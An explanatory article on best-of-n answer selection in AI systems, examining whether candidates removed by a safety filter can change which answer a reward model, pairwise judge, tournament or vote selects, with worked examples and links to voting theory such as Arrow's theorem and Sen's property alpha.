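# Should answers removed by a safety filter still count when an AI system picks the best of several samples?

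## How does an AI system sample several answers, filter them and pick one?

A large language model writes text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on every run. Many AI systems use this variation by sampling several answers to one prompt, discarding any that a safety filter rejects, and returning the best of the rest. The general method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of answers sampled. Some methods of picking the best answer compare the answers with one another, so their result can depend on whether a rejected answer was included in the comparisons before the system discarded it.

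For example, a system might sample three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, and its filter might accept A and B but reject C. A second model picks the better of two answers at a time, and its choices form a cycle in which C beats B, A beats C, and B beats A. The system goes through the answers in the order B, C, A, comparing the winner so far with the next answer. If C is included, it beats B and then loses to A, so the user gets A. If the filter removes C first, the system compares only B and A, and the user gets B.

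In both runs, the user never sees C and the verdict on A against B is the same. The runs differ only in when C drops out. The verdicts here are made up, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses this rule for best-of-n experiments, after shuffling the answers into a random order.

### From the prompt to the answer

Each answer sampled for a prompt is a candidate, and the pool is all the candidates before the filter removes any. The main reason to sample more than one is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a good candidate. Suppose each candidate has a chance γ of being good, and the designers will tolerate a chance ε that the pool contains no good candidate. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, show that (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) samples are enough. If γ is 10% and ε is 5%, that is about 30 samples.

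A safety filter, which can be a model or a rule, then accepts or rejects each candidate. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) describes sampling, rejecting and then ranking as a "typical pipeline". In its version, a learned safety model scores every candidate between 0 and 1. The system keeps those at or above a fixed threshold and returns the one that a second learned model scores highest for quality. Both models make mistakes, and the paper is mainly about safety hacking, its term for when an unsafe answer passes the safety model and then gets the highest quality score of the candidates that remain.

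If no candidate passes the filter, the system described here abstains. A chat product might then show the user a refusal or sample again. If the filter accepts a fraction q of what the model writes for a prompt, all n candidates fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so abstention becomes much less common as the pool grows. When the filter accepts one answer in five, every candidate fails about 41% of the time in a pool of four and about 3% of the time in a pool of sixteen. A system with a large pool will therefore nearly always return something, even on prompts where the filter rejects most of what the model writes.

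### Reward models, pairwise judges and votes

The selector is the component that picks the winner. The most common kind is a reward model, which normally scores each candidate's quality from the prompt and that candidate alone. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call best-of-n with a reward model "widely used". It returns the candidate with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score doesn't change the winner. Although the reward model scores candidates separately, developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. They assume a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and sets the odds that one beats another equal to the ratio of their strengths. An answer of strength 3 would beat an answer of strength 1 three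 times in four.

A pairwise judge is a model that reads two candidates and picks the better one. Turning its verdicts into a winner requires a tournament rule, such as the running champion in the opening example. Hanneke and colleagues instead compare every pair, give a point for each win, and return the candidate with the most points, breaking ties at random. Suppose the pool holds three good answers and five bad ones, and the judge gets every good-against-bad pair right. Each good answer then has at least five wins, while a bad answer can beat only the other bad ones and has at most four. The top scorer is therefore good, however erratic the judge is between two good answers. (The theorem guarantees a good winner but not a particular one, so a switch from A to B would be consistent with it if both were good.) *OpenDeepThink* (2026) uses fewer comparisons. It compares each candidate with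 four others chosen at random and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which produces a single ranking from an incomplete set of comparisons.

The choice of tournament rule depends partly on how many judgements it requires and how long they take. With sixteen candidates, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements. A knockout takes only fifteen, but its four rounds must run one after another, a delay that *GenSelect* (2025) cites as a drawback. *GenSelect* has a model consider the candidates together and reason at length before choosing one. This is not strictly pairwise judging, but it shares the relevant feature that the selector sees other candidates when it judges each one.

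Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, picks an answer by vote. A model works through a problem many times, and the system returns the most common final answer. The hope is that sound solutions agree on one answer while mistaken ones give many different answers. According to the tutorial *llm self consistency and ensemble sampling*, a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points compared with a single run that always took the most likely next word. Voting needs final answers that a program can match, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so it is of little use for essays. Each candidate affects the result only through its one vote, so a candidate that the filter removes before the count has no effect.

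### Two ways a removal can change the winner

In the opening example, the answers were compared in the order B, C, A. With the same circular verdicts, whichever answer comes last wins, because it beats the winner of the first comparison. A random shuffle therefore gives each answer a one-in-three chance of winning, and the effect of removing C depends on which answer the shuffle put last.

| Last in line | Winner if C takes part | Winner if the filter removes C first |
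|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | B |
| C | C | B |

With C last, C would win, but the filter removes it and the system returns a different answer. The filter is meant to do this, because the system should not return C. A system that checked only the final winner would have no answer left at this point and would have to abstain or go back to the other candidates, which is one practical reason for filtering first.

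With A last, C loses before the contest ends, yet filtering it out changes the winner from A to B, both of which pass the filter. This is the only row that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the requirement that the choice between two options not depend on which other options are present. IIA has several formal versions, but this informal one is enough to distinguish these cases. Removing C when it wins does not violate IIA, because the system must replace it and has not reversed any choice it had made between A and B.

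A filter can change the returned answer in two ways, which are easy to confuse when measuring a real system. Suppose engineers switch on a filter and the returned answer changes for 30% of prompts. In some of these cases, the filter removed the old winner because it was unsafe, as intended. In the rest, the old winner passed the filter but lost its place anyway, and these cases need explaining. To separate the two, the engineers have to run the selector on the whole pool as well and check whether its winner is among the removed candidates.

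### Eligibility and evidence

The filter determines whether a candidate is eligible, meaning that the system may return it to the user. Designers can decide separately whether the system may use the candidate as evidence about the other candidates or the prompt. A pipeline that deletes rejected candidates immediately prevents both uses, perhaps without its designers having considered the second.

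A removed candidate could still provide evidence about the other answers or the prompt. If the judge is reasonably good, removed candidate C's win over B is evidence about B's quality. If a worked solution reaches the same number as other solutions, that agreement is some reason to believe the number, even if the filter rejects a passage in the working. If fourteen of sixteen candidates fail the filter, that suggests either that something about the prompt is risky or that the filter is misfiring on it. The system can use all of this evidence without showing the removed text to the user.

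Deleting candidates early keeps unsafe text out of the judge's input and reduces computation. If the filter removes four of sixteen candidates, a tournament over every pair shrinks from 120 comparisons to 66. With a reward model that scores candidates one at a time, the survivors' scores and ranking are the same whether or not the removed candidates were scored. Whether removed candidates should still count as evidence matters most with tournaments and votes.

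CodeMonkeys, a coding system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, separates the decision about which candidates can win from the decision about which ones count in the selection, though its filter is unrelated to safety. For each software problem, it samples ten candidates, each made up of a code change and a test for checking such changes. The system runs the tests on the changes, keeps the three changes that pass the most tests, and picks one of those three in a further step. A change outside the top three can no longer win, but the test that came with it has already helped determine which three were kept.

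### LaMDA and the AI co-scientist

Google's dialogue model LaMDA filtered before it ranked as long ago as 2022. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained one model both to write responses and to predict how human raters would label them. For safety, the labels came from 8,000 dialogues, in some of which crowdworkers deliberately tried to provoke the model into breaking its rules, and a response counted as safe if at least two of three raters cleared it on every safety objective. When the finished system talked to a user, it dropped each candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the survivors by the sum

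3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and returned the top one. The triple weight favours replies that make sense over lively ones. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 gets 3.2, and narrowly beats one with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which gets 3.1.

No term in that sum depends on another candidate, so Thoppilan and colleagues could filter out responses first without changing how the remaining ones ranked against each other.

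The AI co-scientist, a later Google system, filters hypotheses before they enter a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of cooperating programs, all running on Google's Gemini models, that propose research hypotheses for a scientist and rank them. The system fits best-of-n less closely than LaMDA does, because it produces a ranked list and an overview of research directions, and it keeps generating new hypotheses from the leading ones. The tournament uses Elo ratings, as chess does. Every hypothesis starts at 1200, gains points when it wins a pairwise comparison and loses points when it loses one. Beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. For the top-ranked hypotheses, the judge simulates a debate between scientists before giving a verdict.

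The system rejects a research goal if it looks unsafe. If the goal is acceptable, the system still reviews each hypothesis, and those it judges potentially unsafe are "excluded from the tournament", in the paper's words. They are not developed further or shown to the user. The same step therefore makes a hypothesis ineligible to be picked and removes it as evidence in the ranking.

Excluding a hypothesis could change the order of those that remain, which could not happen in LaMDA. A hypothesis's Elo rating depends on which opponents it has met and on the results of those matches. The co-scientist also prioritises matches between similar hypotheses, so an excluded hypothesis would have been matched mostly with similar ones, and its absence is most likely to change their ratings.

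The system may still make some use of a hypothesis that it excludes from the tournament. The co-scientist's meta-review agent looks for recurring patterns across reviews and tournament debates and passes them to the other components as feedback. It also gives the system an overview of where the research is heading, so that the system can alert the user if a direction appears unsafe. Gottweis and colleagues describe this agent as drawing on "all reviews". If that includes reviews of excluded hypotheses, the co-scientist already learns from candidates that it will neither rank nor return.

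## Under which selection rules can removing a losing answer change the winner?

Removing a losing answer never changes the winner if each candidate's score depends on that candidate alone. This is not guaranteed in general for rules that compare candidates with one another or rescale their scores against the pool, but several of these rules do keep the same winner under conditions a designer can check.

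To isolate the effect of the selection rule, this section holds scores and comparisons fixed. A reward model gives a candidate the same score whatever else is in the pool, and a pairwise judge gives the same verdict on A against B, or the same chance of each verdict if its verdicts vary, whether or not C is present. The test is to start with a pool whose winner passes the safety filter, remove one or more losers, and see whether the same rule picks the same winner from the remaining candidates.

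### A reward model that scores each candidate alone

This selector picks the same answer whether the system filters before or after ranking. We write r(y) for the score of candidate y, and S for the set of candidates that pass the filter.

1. Filtering first returns the member of S with the highest r.
2. Ranking first sorts the whole pool by r and returns the first member of S on the list, which is also the member of S with the highest r, because any survivor with a higher score would have come earlier.

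The proof assumes that r(y) stays the same when other candidates are removed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes best-of-n as picking the largest entry in a list of rewards, one per candidate. Deleting some entries doesn't change the others. The proof also covers some more elaborate scores. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, scored every step, and multiplied each solution's step scores together. That product depends only on the solution's own steps, so removing other solutions doesn't change it.

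If two remaining answers share the top score and the program picks between them at random, two runs can return different answers even when nothing is removed. Such ties should be rare when a reward model outputs a long decimal, but they are common when a language model scores answers on a coarse scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that coarse scores tied in 67% of pairs in a test with 5,000 prompts and four candidates per prompt. If the system breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as always preferring the candidate it sampled earlier, the ranking has no ties and the proof holds.

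Designers use other selectors because comparing answers often works better than scoring them one at a time. In Landesberg's test with two candidates per prompt, the judge achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random pick when it scored the candidates separately and 61.2% when it compared them directly. The judge in *OpenDeepThink* got 86% of 500 test pairs right when it compared the two answers and 59% when it scored each alone. But in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader that scored each proof separately picked better proofs than an all-pairs tournament or a knockout at every pool size. A designer with a strong enough scorer may therefore be able to use a rule that removed candidates can't affect without losing any accuracy.

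### Scores rescaled against the pool

A system may score candidates on several criteria and put the scores on a common scale before adding them up. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest score in the pool and divides by the range, so the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. With a single criterion, removing a losing candidate may change the scaled scores but not their order, so the winner stays the same.

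Removing a losing answer can change the winner when the selection rule is a weighted sum of two criteria, such as helpfulness with a weight of 0.6 and accuracy with a weight of 0.4.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Total with C in the pool | Total without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
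| C | 0 | 6 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0 | – |

Removing C from the pool changes the winner from B to A. C is no better than A or B on anything, but including it widens the helpfulness range from three points to nine. B trails A by three points on helpfulness. That gap is a third of the range with C in the pool, which puts B 0.2 behind A. Once C is removed, the gap is the whole range and puts B 0.6 behind. B's lead on accuracy gives it 0.4 over A in both cases.

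A and B tie when the helpfulness range is 4.5, because B's deficit then lowers its score by exactly 0.4. So if C's accuracy lies between 6 and 8, C's presence makes B win whenever C's helpfulness is below 4.5, and otherwise doesn't affect the winner unless C itself wins or ties. In general, one raw point on a criterion is worth the criterion's weight divided by its range, so removing a losing answer can change the winner only by changing a range. Removing losing answers that set neither the highest nor the lowest score on any criterion therefore has no effect on the winner. No removal can put B ahead of A if A is at least as good as B on every criterion.

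Decision analysts call this effect rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear. They showed that in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for ranking options on several criteria, adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the existing ones. They proposed scaling each criterion by the best option's score instead of by the whole set. *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar step for ordinary weighted sums, dividing every score by the highest score on that criterion. This fixes the example above because C isn't the best on any criterion, so A beats B by 0.9 to 0.8 with or without C.

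Scaling by the best score is less reassuring when a safety filter removes the answers. An unsafe answer may get the highest helpfulness score in the pool because it fully complied with a request that the other answers partly declined. Removing it then changes the best score, which the scaling depends on.

Removing an option can also change the ranking under other pool-based scalings. TOPSIS is a standard method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal profile and a worst one, both built from the options in the set. *A VIKOR and TOPSIS focused reanalysis of the MADM methods* (2020) found that eliminating the worst option could reorder the rest under conventional TOPSIS. A logarithmic scaling avoided this, but the evidence is only two worked examples. According to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023), some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every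 method of this family.

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the TOPSIS idea to reward a language model's answers during training, not to pick one for a user. A judge compares every pair among eight answers on each criterion. The method turns the results into win rates, scales and weights them, and rewards an answer for being close to the best observed profile and far from the worst. When Shen and colleagues replaced the observed profiles with fixed ones, the trained model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 63.02 to 60.81. So making an answer's score depend on the rest of the pool can be deliberate and measurably useful, at least in training.

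A designer can avoid this dependence by setting the bounds in advance. If both criteria run from 0 to 10, A always gets 0.78 and B always gets 0.68. Each candidate's score is again independent of the other candidates, so the two-line proof applies. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared scaling by a range known in advance with scoring each sample against the rest of its batch, again in training, and got similar results from both. Fixed bounds require knowing the range beforehand, which is easy for marks out of ten and harder for a reward model whose output has no natural limits.

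### Average win rate in a round robin

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of candidates, and the rule picks the one with the highest average win rate. A judge that samples its verdicts won't always give the same verdict on a pair, so this example uses fixed probabilities. Suppose A beats B 45% of the time, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time.

| Candidate | Average win rate with C | Average win rate without C |
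|---|---|---|
| A | (0.45 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.675 | 0.45 |
| B | (0.55 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.575 | 0.55 |
| C | (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25 | – |

A wins with C in the pool, and B wins without it. There is no cycle here: B beats both of the others more often than not, and A usually beats C. The result changes because average win rate also counts margins. Against C, A does better than B by 0.30, which outweighs its head-to-head deficit of 0.10. (Whether A's big margin over C is a good reason to prefer A is a question about evidence, and the arithmetic can't settle it.)

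Removing C can therefore move the win from A to B only if A does better against C than B does. Removing other candidates can't make A lose if A beats each rival at least half the time and does at least as well as that rival against every other candidate. If a judge's verdicts follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, the winner always meets this condition, because a stronger candidate is more likely to beat any given opponent. The judge in the example is far from that model, under which its odds of 9 to 1 for A over C and 1.5 to 1 for B over C would imply that A beats B six times in seven.

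One response is to discard the margins and count each pair as a win or a loss, as Hanneke and colleagues do. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that also subtracts a point for each loss, and traces the approach, now better known as Copeland's method, to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century. If B's 55% against A counts as a win, B has two wins and A has one, so B is chosen with or without C.

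Counting wins can still go wrong when the verdicts contain cycles. Suppose five candidates get these results:

- A beats C, D and E.
- B beats A and E.
- C beats B and D.
- D beats B and E.
- E beats C.

A wins with three victories, and no other answer has more than two. If the filter removes C and D, A has only its victory over E left, while B still has both of its victories, so B wins. Removing only one loser could not have put B ahead. When there are no tied comparisons and one answer leads outright, a single removal takes at most one win from the leader, so a rival can draw level but not overtake. This limit offers little protection when a safety filter can remove half the pool at once.

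Counting wins does satisfy a weaker requirement than IIA. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) calls it independence of irrelevant defeats. The requirement is that changing the result between two other candidates must not switch the winner from A to B. The result of C against D isn't part of A's total or B's, so changing it can't reverse their order. Removing C is a bigger change, because it also erases the results of A and B against C.

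### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

*OpenDeepThink* uses Bradley–Terry ratings instead of raw win rates because win rates underrate a candidate that happened to face strong opponents. The ratings correct for opponents' strength but still depend on which opponents each candidate faced.

In the win-rate example, removing C changes the winner under a Bradley–Terry fit. When every candidate plays every other equally often, the fit ranks them in the same order as their win totals. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* restates this familiar result. Suppose the judge compares each pair 100 times and the results match the percentages above. Fitting all 300 comparisons gives strengths of about 3.49 for A, 2.61 for B and 1 for C. With those strengths, A should beat B 57% of the time, although it won only 45 of their 100 comparisons. If the system removes C and refits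 the model to the A–B comparisons alone, B ranks first.

Instead of refitting, the system can rate the whole pool once and then pick the highest-rated candidate that passes the filter. The ratings no longer change after that, so a winner that passes the filter always keeps its place. The same approach works for average win rates, win counts and pool-scaled scores. Removed candidates still affect the outcome, though, because their comparisons help determine the survivors' ratings. In the example, A would win because of its results against an answer that the system can't return. The choice between rating the pool once and refitting on the survivors therefore determines whether removed candidates count as evidence.

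The same choice arises with Elo ratings. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a pairwise judge that reasons at length before each verdict. When the system needs a rating for every candidate, the judge compares all pairs, or a sample of them to save computation, and the system converts the wins and losses to Elo ratings. In one training experiment, each candidate in a group of eight faced four random opponents. When the system needs only the best candidate, it can use a knockout tournament with random pairings.

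The two procedures performed almost equally well. With eight candidate solutions per maths problem, the larger version of the judge reached 90.3% accuracy using Elo ratings and 90.0% using the knockout. But Elo ratings rank the whole pool, so if the filter removes the top candidate, the system can return the next one down. A knockout produces a winner but not a complete ranking, so if the filter removes the winner, the system has to run more comparisons or accept a rough substitute for second place.

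Even if every verdict stays the same, removing a losing answer can change the winner when the pool determines which comparisons the system makes. *AutoSG* (2026) generates programs for solving optimisation problems, runs a tournament with pairings chosen for how informative they are expected to be, and selects the program with the highest final Elo rating. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) first has the judge compare neighbouring candidates in a random ring. The leaders become "pivots", the reference opponents for later comparisons. If the safety filter runs last, an unsafe answer that does well in the ring becomes a pivot. If the filter runs first, another candidate takes that role, so the remaining candidates face a different opponent.

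### Knockouts

In a knockout, removing a losing candidate can change the winner. The opening example was in effect a three-candidate knockout in which A went straight to the final. C eliminated B, the only candidate that could beat A, and then lost to A.

*Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) notes that a knockout's winner can depend heavily on the bracket, and describes research on when an organiser who knows every pairwise result can choose a bracket that makes their preferred competitor win. A safety filter can unintentionally rearrange the bracket when it removes an answer, and the extent of the change depends on how the program handles the empty place.

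One option is to leave the removed candidate's place in the bracket empty, so that its opponent gets a bye and advances without a match. Removing a candidate that would have lost its first match then doesn't change the winner, because its opponent would have advanced anyway. In a full bracket of sixteen, the filter could remove all eight first-round losers without changing the winner.

The program can instead close up the list and pair the remaining answers afresh, in which case removing even a first-round loser can change the winner. Suppose the list is A, C, B, D, and that A beats C, A beats D, D beats B, and B beats A. In the full bracket, A beats C, D beats B, and A beats D in the final. If the program deletes C but leaves its place empty, A still wins. If it closes up the list, B beats A, D gets a bye, and D beats B in the final.

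Published methods tend to pair answers from whatever list they receive. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) decide each match by a vote among several language models, each of which judges one aspect of the answers, such as logical soundness. When the number of candidates isn't a power of two, the last on the list gets a first-round bye. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) pair answers at random in each round and advance any answer left unpaired. Their method grades answers by averaging the marks each one receives across its matches. Because the judge also reads the opponent when marking an answer, an answer that keeps its place can still get a different grade if a new opponent takes the removed answer's slot.

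Guan and Du also tested how much the bracket matters by drawing five random brackets for each problem. The widest spread in accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, or four problems, on a set of 93 competition maths problems. They attribute the small spread mostly to pools with several correct answers, where another correct answer can still win if one gets a bad draw. Accuracy can miss changes in the winner, however, because it stays the same when one correct answer replaces another. A user who cares about tone or clarity may still get a noticeably different answer.

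### A running champion

The running-champion rule from the opening example, which *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses, is a knockout with a very lopsided bracket. Under this rule, removing a losing answer can change the winner only if that answer won at least one comparison. A challenger that loses leaves the champion in place, so removing it changes nothing. If the first candidate loses its first comparison, the second becomes champion, as it would have if it had started first. Removing a temporary champion, like C in the opening example, can change the winner because the candidate it beat might otherwise have lasted longer.

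There are usually few temporary champions. If the judge's verdicts fit a consistent ranking and the order is random, the candidate in position k becomes champion exactly when it is the best of the first k, which has probability 1/k. In a pool of sixteen, the expected number of champions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, or about 3.4, including the final winner. The other twelve or thirteen candidates each lose their only comparison, so the filter could delete all of them without changing the result. Deleting the two or three temporary champions is also harmless if the judge is perfectly consistent, but it can change the winner if the judge's verdicts contain cycles.

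### When no removal can matter

Removing a losing candidate can't change the winner under a knockout or a running champion if the judge is transitive, gives the same verdict every time it compares the same two candidates, and never declares a tie. A judge is transitive if, whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Under these conditions, one candidate beats all the others, so it wins every match it plays, whatever the bracket or order and whichever other candidates are removed.

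This argument requires only a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other head to head. Such a candidate wins a knockout even if the candidates below it form cycles. It also wins when the rule counts wins, because no other candidate can have a perfect record. If the filter removes only other candidates, the Condorcet winner still beats all those that remain, so it still wins under all these rules.

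Average win rate doesn't give this protection. In the earlier example, B was the Condorcet winner, meaning it won more than half its comparisons with each opponent, but A had the higher average win rate while C was in the pool. The Bradley–Terry fit also put A first. If the judge has no cycles, then, removing a losing answer can't change the winner of a knockout, but it can still change the winner under a rule that averages over opponents.

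If the filter removes the Condorcet winner itself, full transitivity matters again. Under a transitive judge, the best survivor beats all the other survivors, so every bracket returns it, and filtering first gives the same answer as going down the complete ranking. Without transitivity, the remaining candidates may form a cycle, and the replacement can depend on the bracket and on which other losers the filter removed. Real judges are nearly transitive. Guan and Du tested individual judges and found their verdicts consistent in 89% to 98% of groups of three.

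### Pool dependence and noise

A winner can also change because the system ran the tournament again, since many of these methods involve chance. The program may shuffle the candidates, draw a new bracket or break ties at random, and the judge may give a different verdict on the same pair. Guan and Du, for example, ask each judge about a pair twice, once in each order, and pick a preference at random if the two answers disagree. If engineers remove C, rerun everything and see a new winner, chance alone may have caused the change.

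This effect can be large. In a version of the win-rate example with the same probabilities, the judge gives one verdict per pair, and the system returns the candidate with the most wins, breaking three-way ties at random. With C in the pool, the system returns A 48% of the time, B 40.5% and C 11.5%. Two separate runs on the same three candidates would return different winners 59% of the time, even with nothing removed.

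If the engineers run the full tournament, remove C, and collect a fresh verdict on A against B, one survivor would replace the other as winner in about 45% of trials. If they reuse the first run's verdict on A against B, that happens in only 7.5% of trials. Those trials are the true cases of pool dependence. In each of them, all three candidates had one win, the random tie-break picked A or B, and the pick had lost to the other survivor.

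Saving the verdicts is thus the cleanest way to separate the two effects. The engineers should also save the bracket or shuffled order and the outcome of any random tie-break. Saving the order also helps because reshuffling can change which answer the judge reads first. In Guan and Du's single-order verdicts, the judges chose the first answer 32% to 68% of the time, depending on the task and on which model wrote the answers.

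If saved verdicts aren't available, the engineers can repeat the tournament many times with and without C and compare how often each survivor wins. Under a rule where chance only adds noise to each candidate's own score, removing C can't lower A's chance of winning, because if A has the highest score in the full pool, it still has the highest score without C. So if A's win rate falls by more than sampling error would explain, the rule is the likely cause. In the opening example with a random shuffle, A wins a third of the time when C takes part and never when it doesn't. In the one-verdict round robin, A's win rate falls only from 48% to 45%, so the engineers would need thousands of runs to distinguish the fall from sampling error.

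## How does this differ from a candidate leaving an election?

When a candidate leaves an election, the voters stay, and their ballots still show how they rank everyone else. A safety filter that removes an answer can also remove the results of that answer's comparisons, and in self-consistency it removes the answer's vote. The aims also differ, because elections have to be fair and hard to rig, whereas best-of-n is used to find out which answer is better. Comparisons with a third answer may help with that.

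In voting theory, a spoiler is a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described one in the 1780s. Young (1994) sets out Condorcet's 81-voter example in *Optimal Group Decisions*.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
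| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

Condorcet was criticizing the Borda count, which his rival Jean-Charles de Borda had proposed. With three candidates, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. In Condorcet's example, Paul wins with 109 points to Peter's 101 and Jack's 33. If Jack withdraws and officials recount the same ballots, Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40.

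Spoilers may be less common than such examples suggest. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, examined cases in which removing losing candidates makes the winner on points lose. His simulations suggested that the more extreme forms are very unlikely in practice, but he simulated voters, so his results don't give a rate for judge models.

### Three conditions with one name

Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, illustrated IIA with a candidate who dies after the voters have cast their ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that this example doesn't fit his formal condition. A death changes which candidates are available but not the voters' opinions, whereas Arrow's condition is about what happens when opinions change. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, and Bordes and Tideman later defended Arrow.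 At least three conditions are now called IIA, including one from the psychology of choice.

| Condition | What changes | What must stay the same | Where it matters in best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's | Voters' opinions of other options | The group's ranking of A and B | Combining several judges or criteria |
| Sen's property alpha | The menu shrinks but still includes the winner | The winner | Any selector used with a filter |
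| Luce's | The menu | The ratio of A's chance of winning to B's | Selectors that involve chance |

Arrow's condition applies to two sets of ballots from the same voters on the same candidates. If every voter ranks A and B in the same order in both sets, the group ranking must also keep A and B in the same order. The Borda count breaks this rule. Suppose the ten voters who ranked Paul, Jack, Peter had instead ranked Paul, Peter, Jack. Every voter would still rank Peter and Paul in the same order as before, but Peter would then have 111 points and win.

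The economist Amartya Sen set out property alpha in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). If a chooser picks A from a menu, the chooser must still pick A from any smaller menu that includes it. This is the condition that a selector breaks when removing a losing answer changes its winner. (Sen later argued that a menu can carry information, in which case breaking the rule may be reasonable.)

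A method can satisfy property alpha and break Arrow's condition. Suppose officials publish the Borda totals and go down the list if a candidate can't serve. Paul then still wins if Jack withdraws, but he wins because of what voters thought of Jack. A system that rates the whole pool once and returns the highest-rated answer that passes the filter works the same way.

A rule can also satisfy Arrow's condition but violate property alpha. A majority vote between two candidates depends only on opinions about those two, as Arrow's condition requires. But majority votes among three candidates can form a cycle, in which each candidate loses to one of the others head to head. Suppose a rule always picks one winner and follows the majority when two candidates remain. Whichever candidate it picks from the cycle, removing the one that candidate beats makes the winner lose, which property alpha forbids.

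Luce's condition, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), applies to choices that involve chance. If a selector picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, the condition requires it to pick A two-thirds of the time and B one-third when C is removed. A system that draws answers one at a time until the filter accepts one meets this condition exactly. For choices between two options, the condition leads to the Bradley–Terry model. The opening example with a random shuffle violates the condition badly, because A and B are equally likely to win with C in the pool, but A never wins without C.

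Luce's condition is too strict to be a general test of a selector. Suppose a selector picks A and B equally often, and the pool then gains an exact copy of A. The selector might reasonably give A and its copy a quarter of the wins each and leave B with half. That halves the ratio of A's chance to B's, which violates Luce's condition. The economist Gérard Debreu raised an objection of this kind in 1960. Property alpha is the more useful test for a safety filter.

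### Arrow's theorem and the single reward model

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining voters' rankings can satisfy his version of IIA and four other conditions:

- The method accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- It puts A above B if every voter does.
- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

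Arrow's theorem does not apply to a single reward model, because there is only one rater and so no rankings to combine. Copying its ranking satisfies every condition except the ban on dictators, and there are no other voters for that ban to protect. A dictator in Arrow's sense can be harmless even on a committee. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is Zelig, who adopts the opinions of whoever sits next to him on a committee of three. Although he only follows others, he is always on the winning side of a majority vote, which makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition.

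A reward model also gives numbers, which Arrow's framework leaves out. A panel of several raters can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using numbers or grades. Suppose three judges grade A as good, good and poor, and B as excellent, acceptable and acceptable. Ranking by the median grade puts A above B, whatever grades C gets. With an odd number of judges, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades.

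Grades help only if every judge means the same thing by them. If one judge's "good" may be another's "poor", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings would, and a close relative of Arrow's result applies again. Sen found that numerical scores, similarly, help only if the system can compare them across raters. Min–max scaling is meant to make scores comparable, but it sets the scale using the pool itself.

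Arrow's theorem applies again when a system has several judges or criteria and combines only their rankings. Suppose three judges rank the answers from the opening example as follows:

- Accuracy: B, A, C
- Clarity: A, C, B
- Completeness: C, B, A

Two of the three judges put B above A, two put A above C, and two put C above B. This is the cycle from the opening example, even though each judge is consistent, so Guan and Du's multi-judge tournaments could produce such a cycle too. The mathematician Kenneth May used the same reasoning in 1954 to explain why one person's choices between pairs of options can be circular. It may also explain some of the cycles in a single judge model's verdicts, if the model weighs several criteria at once.

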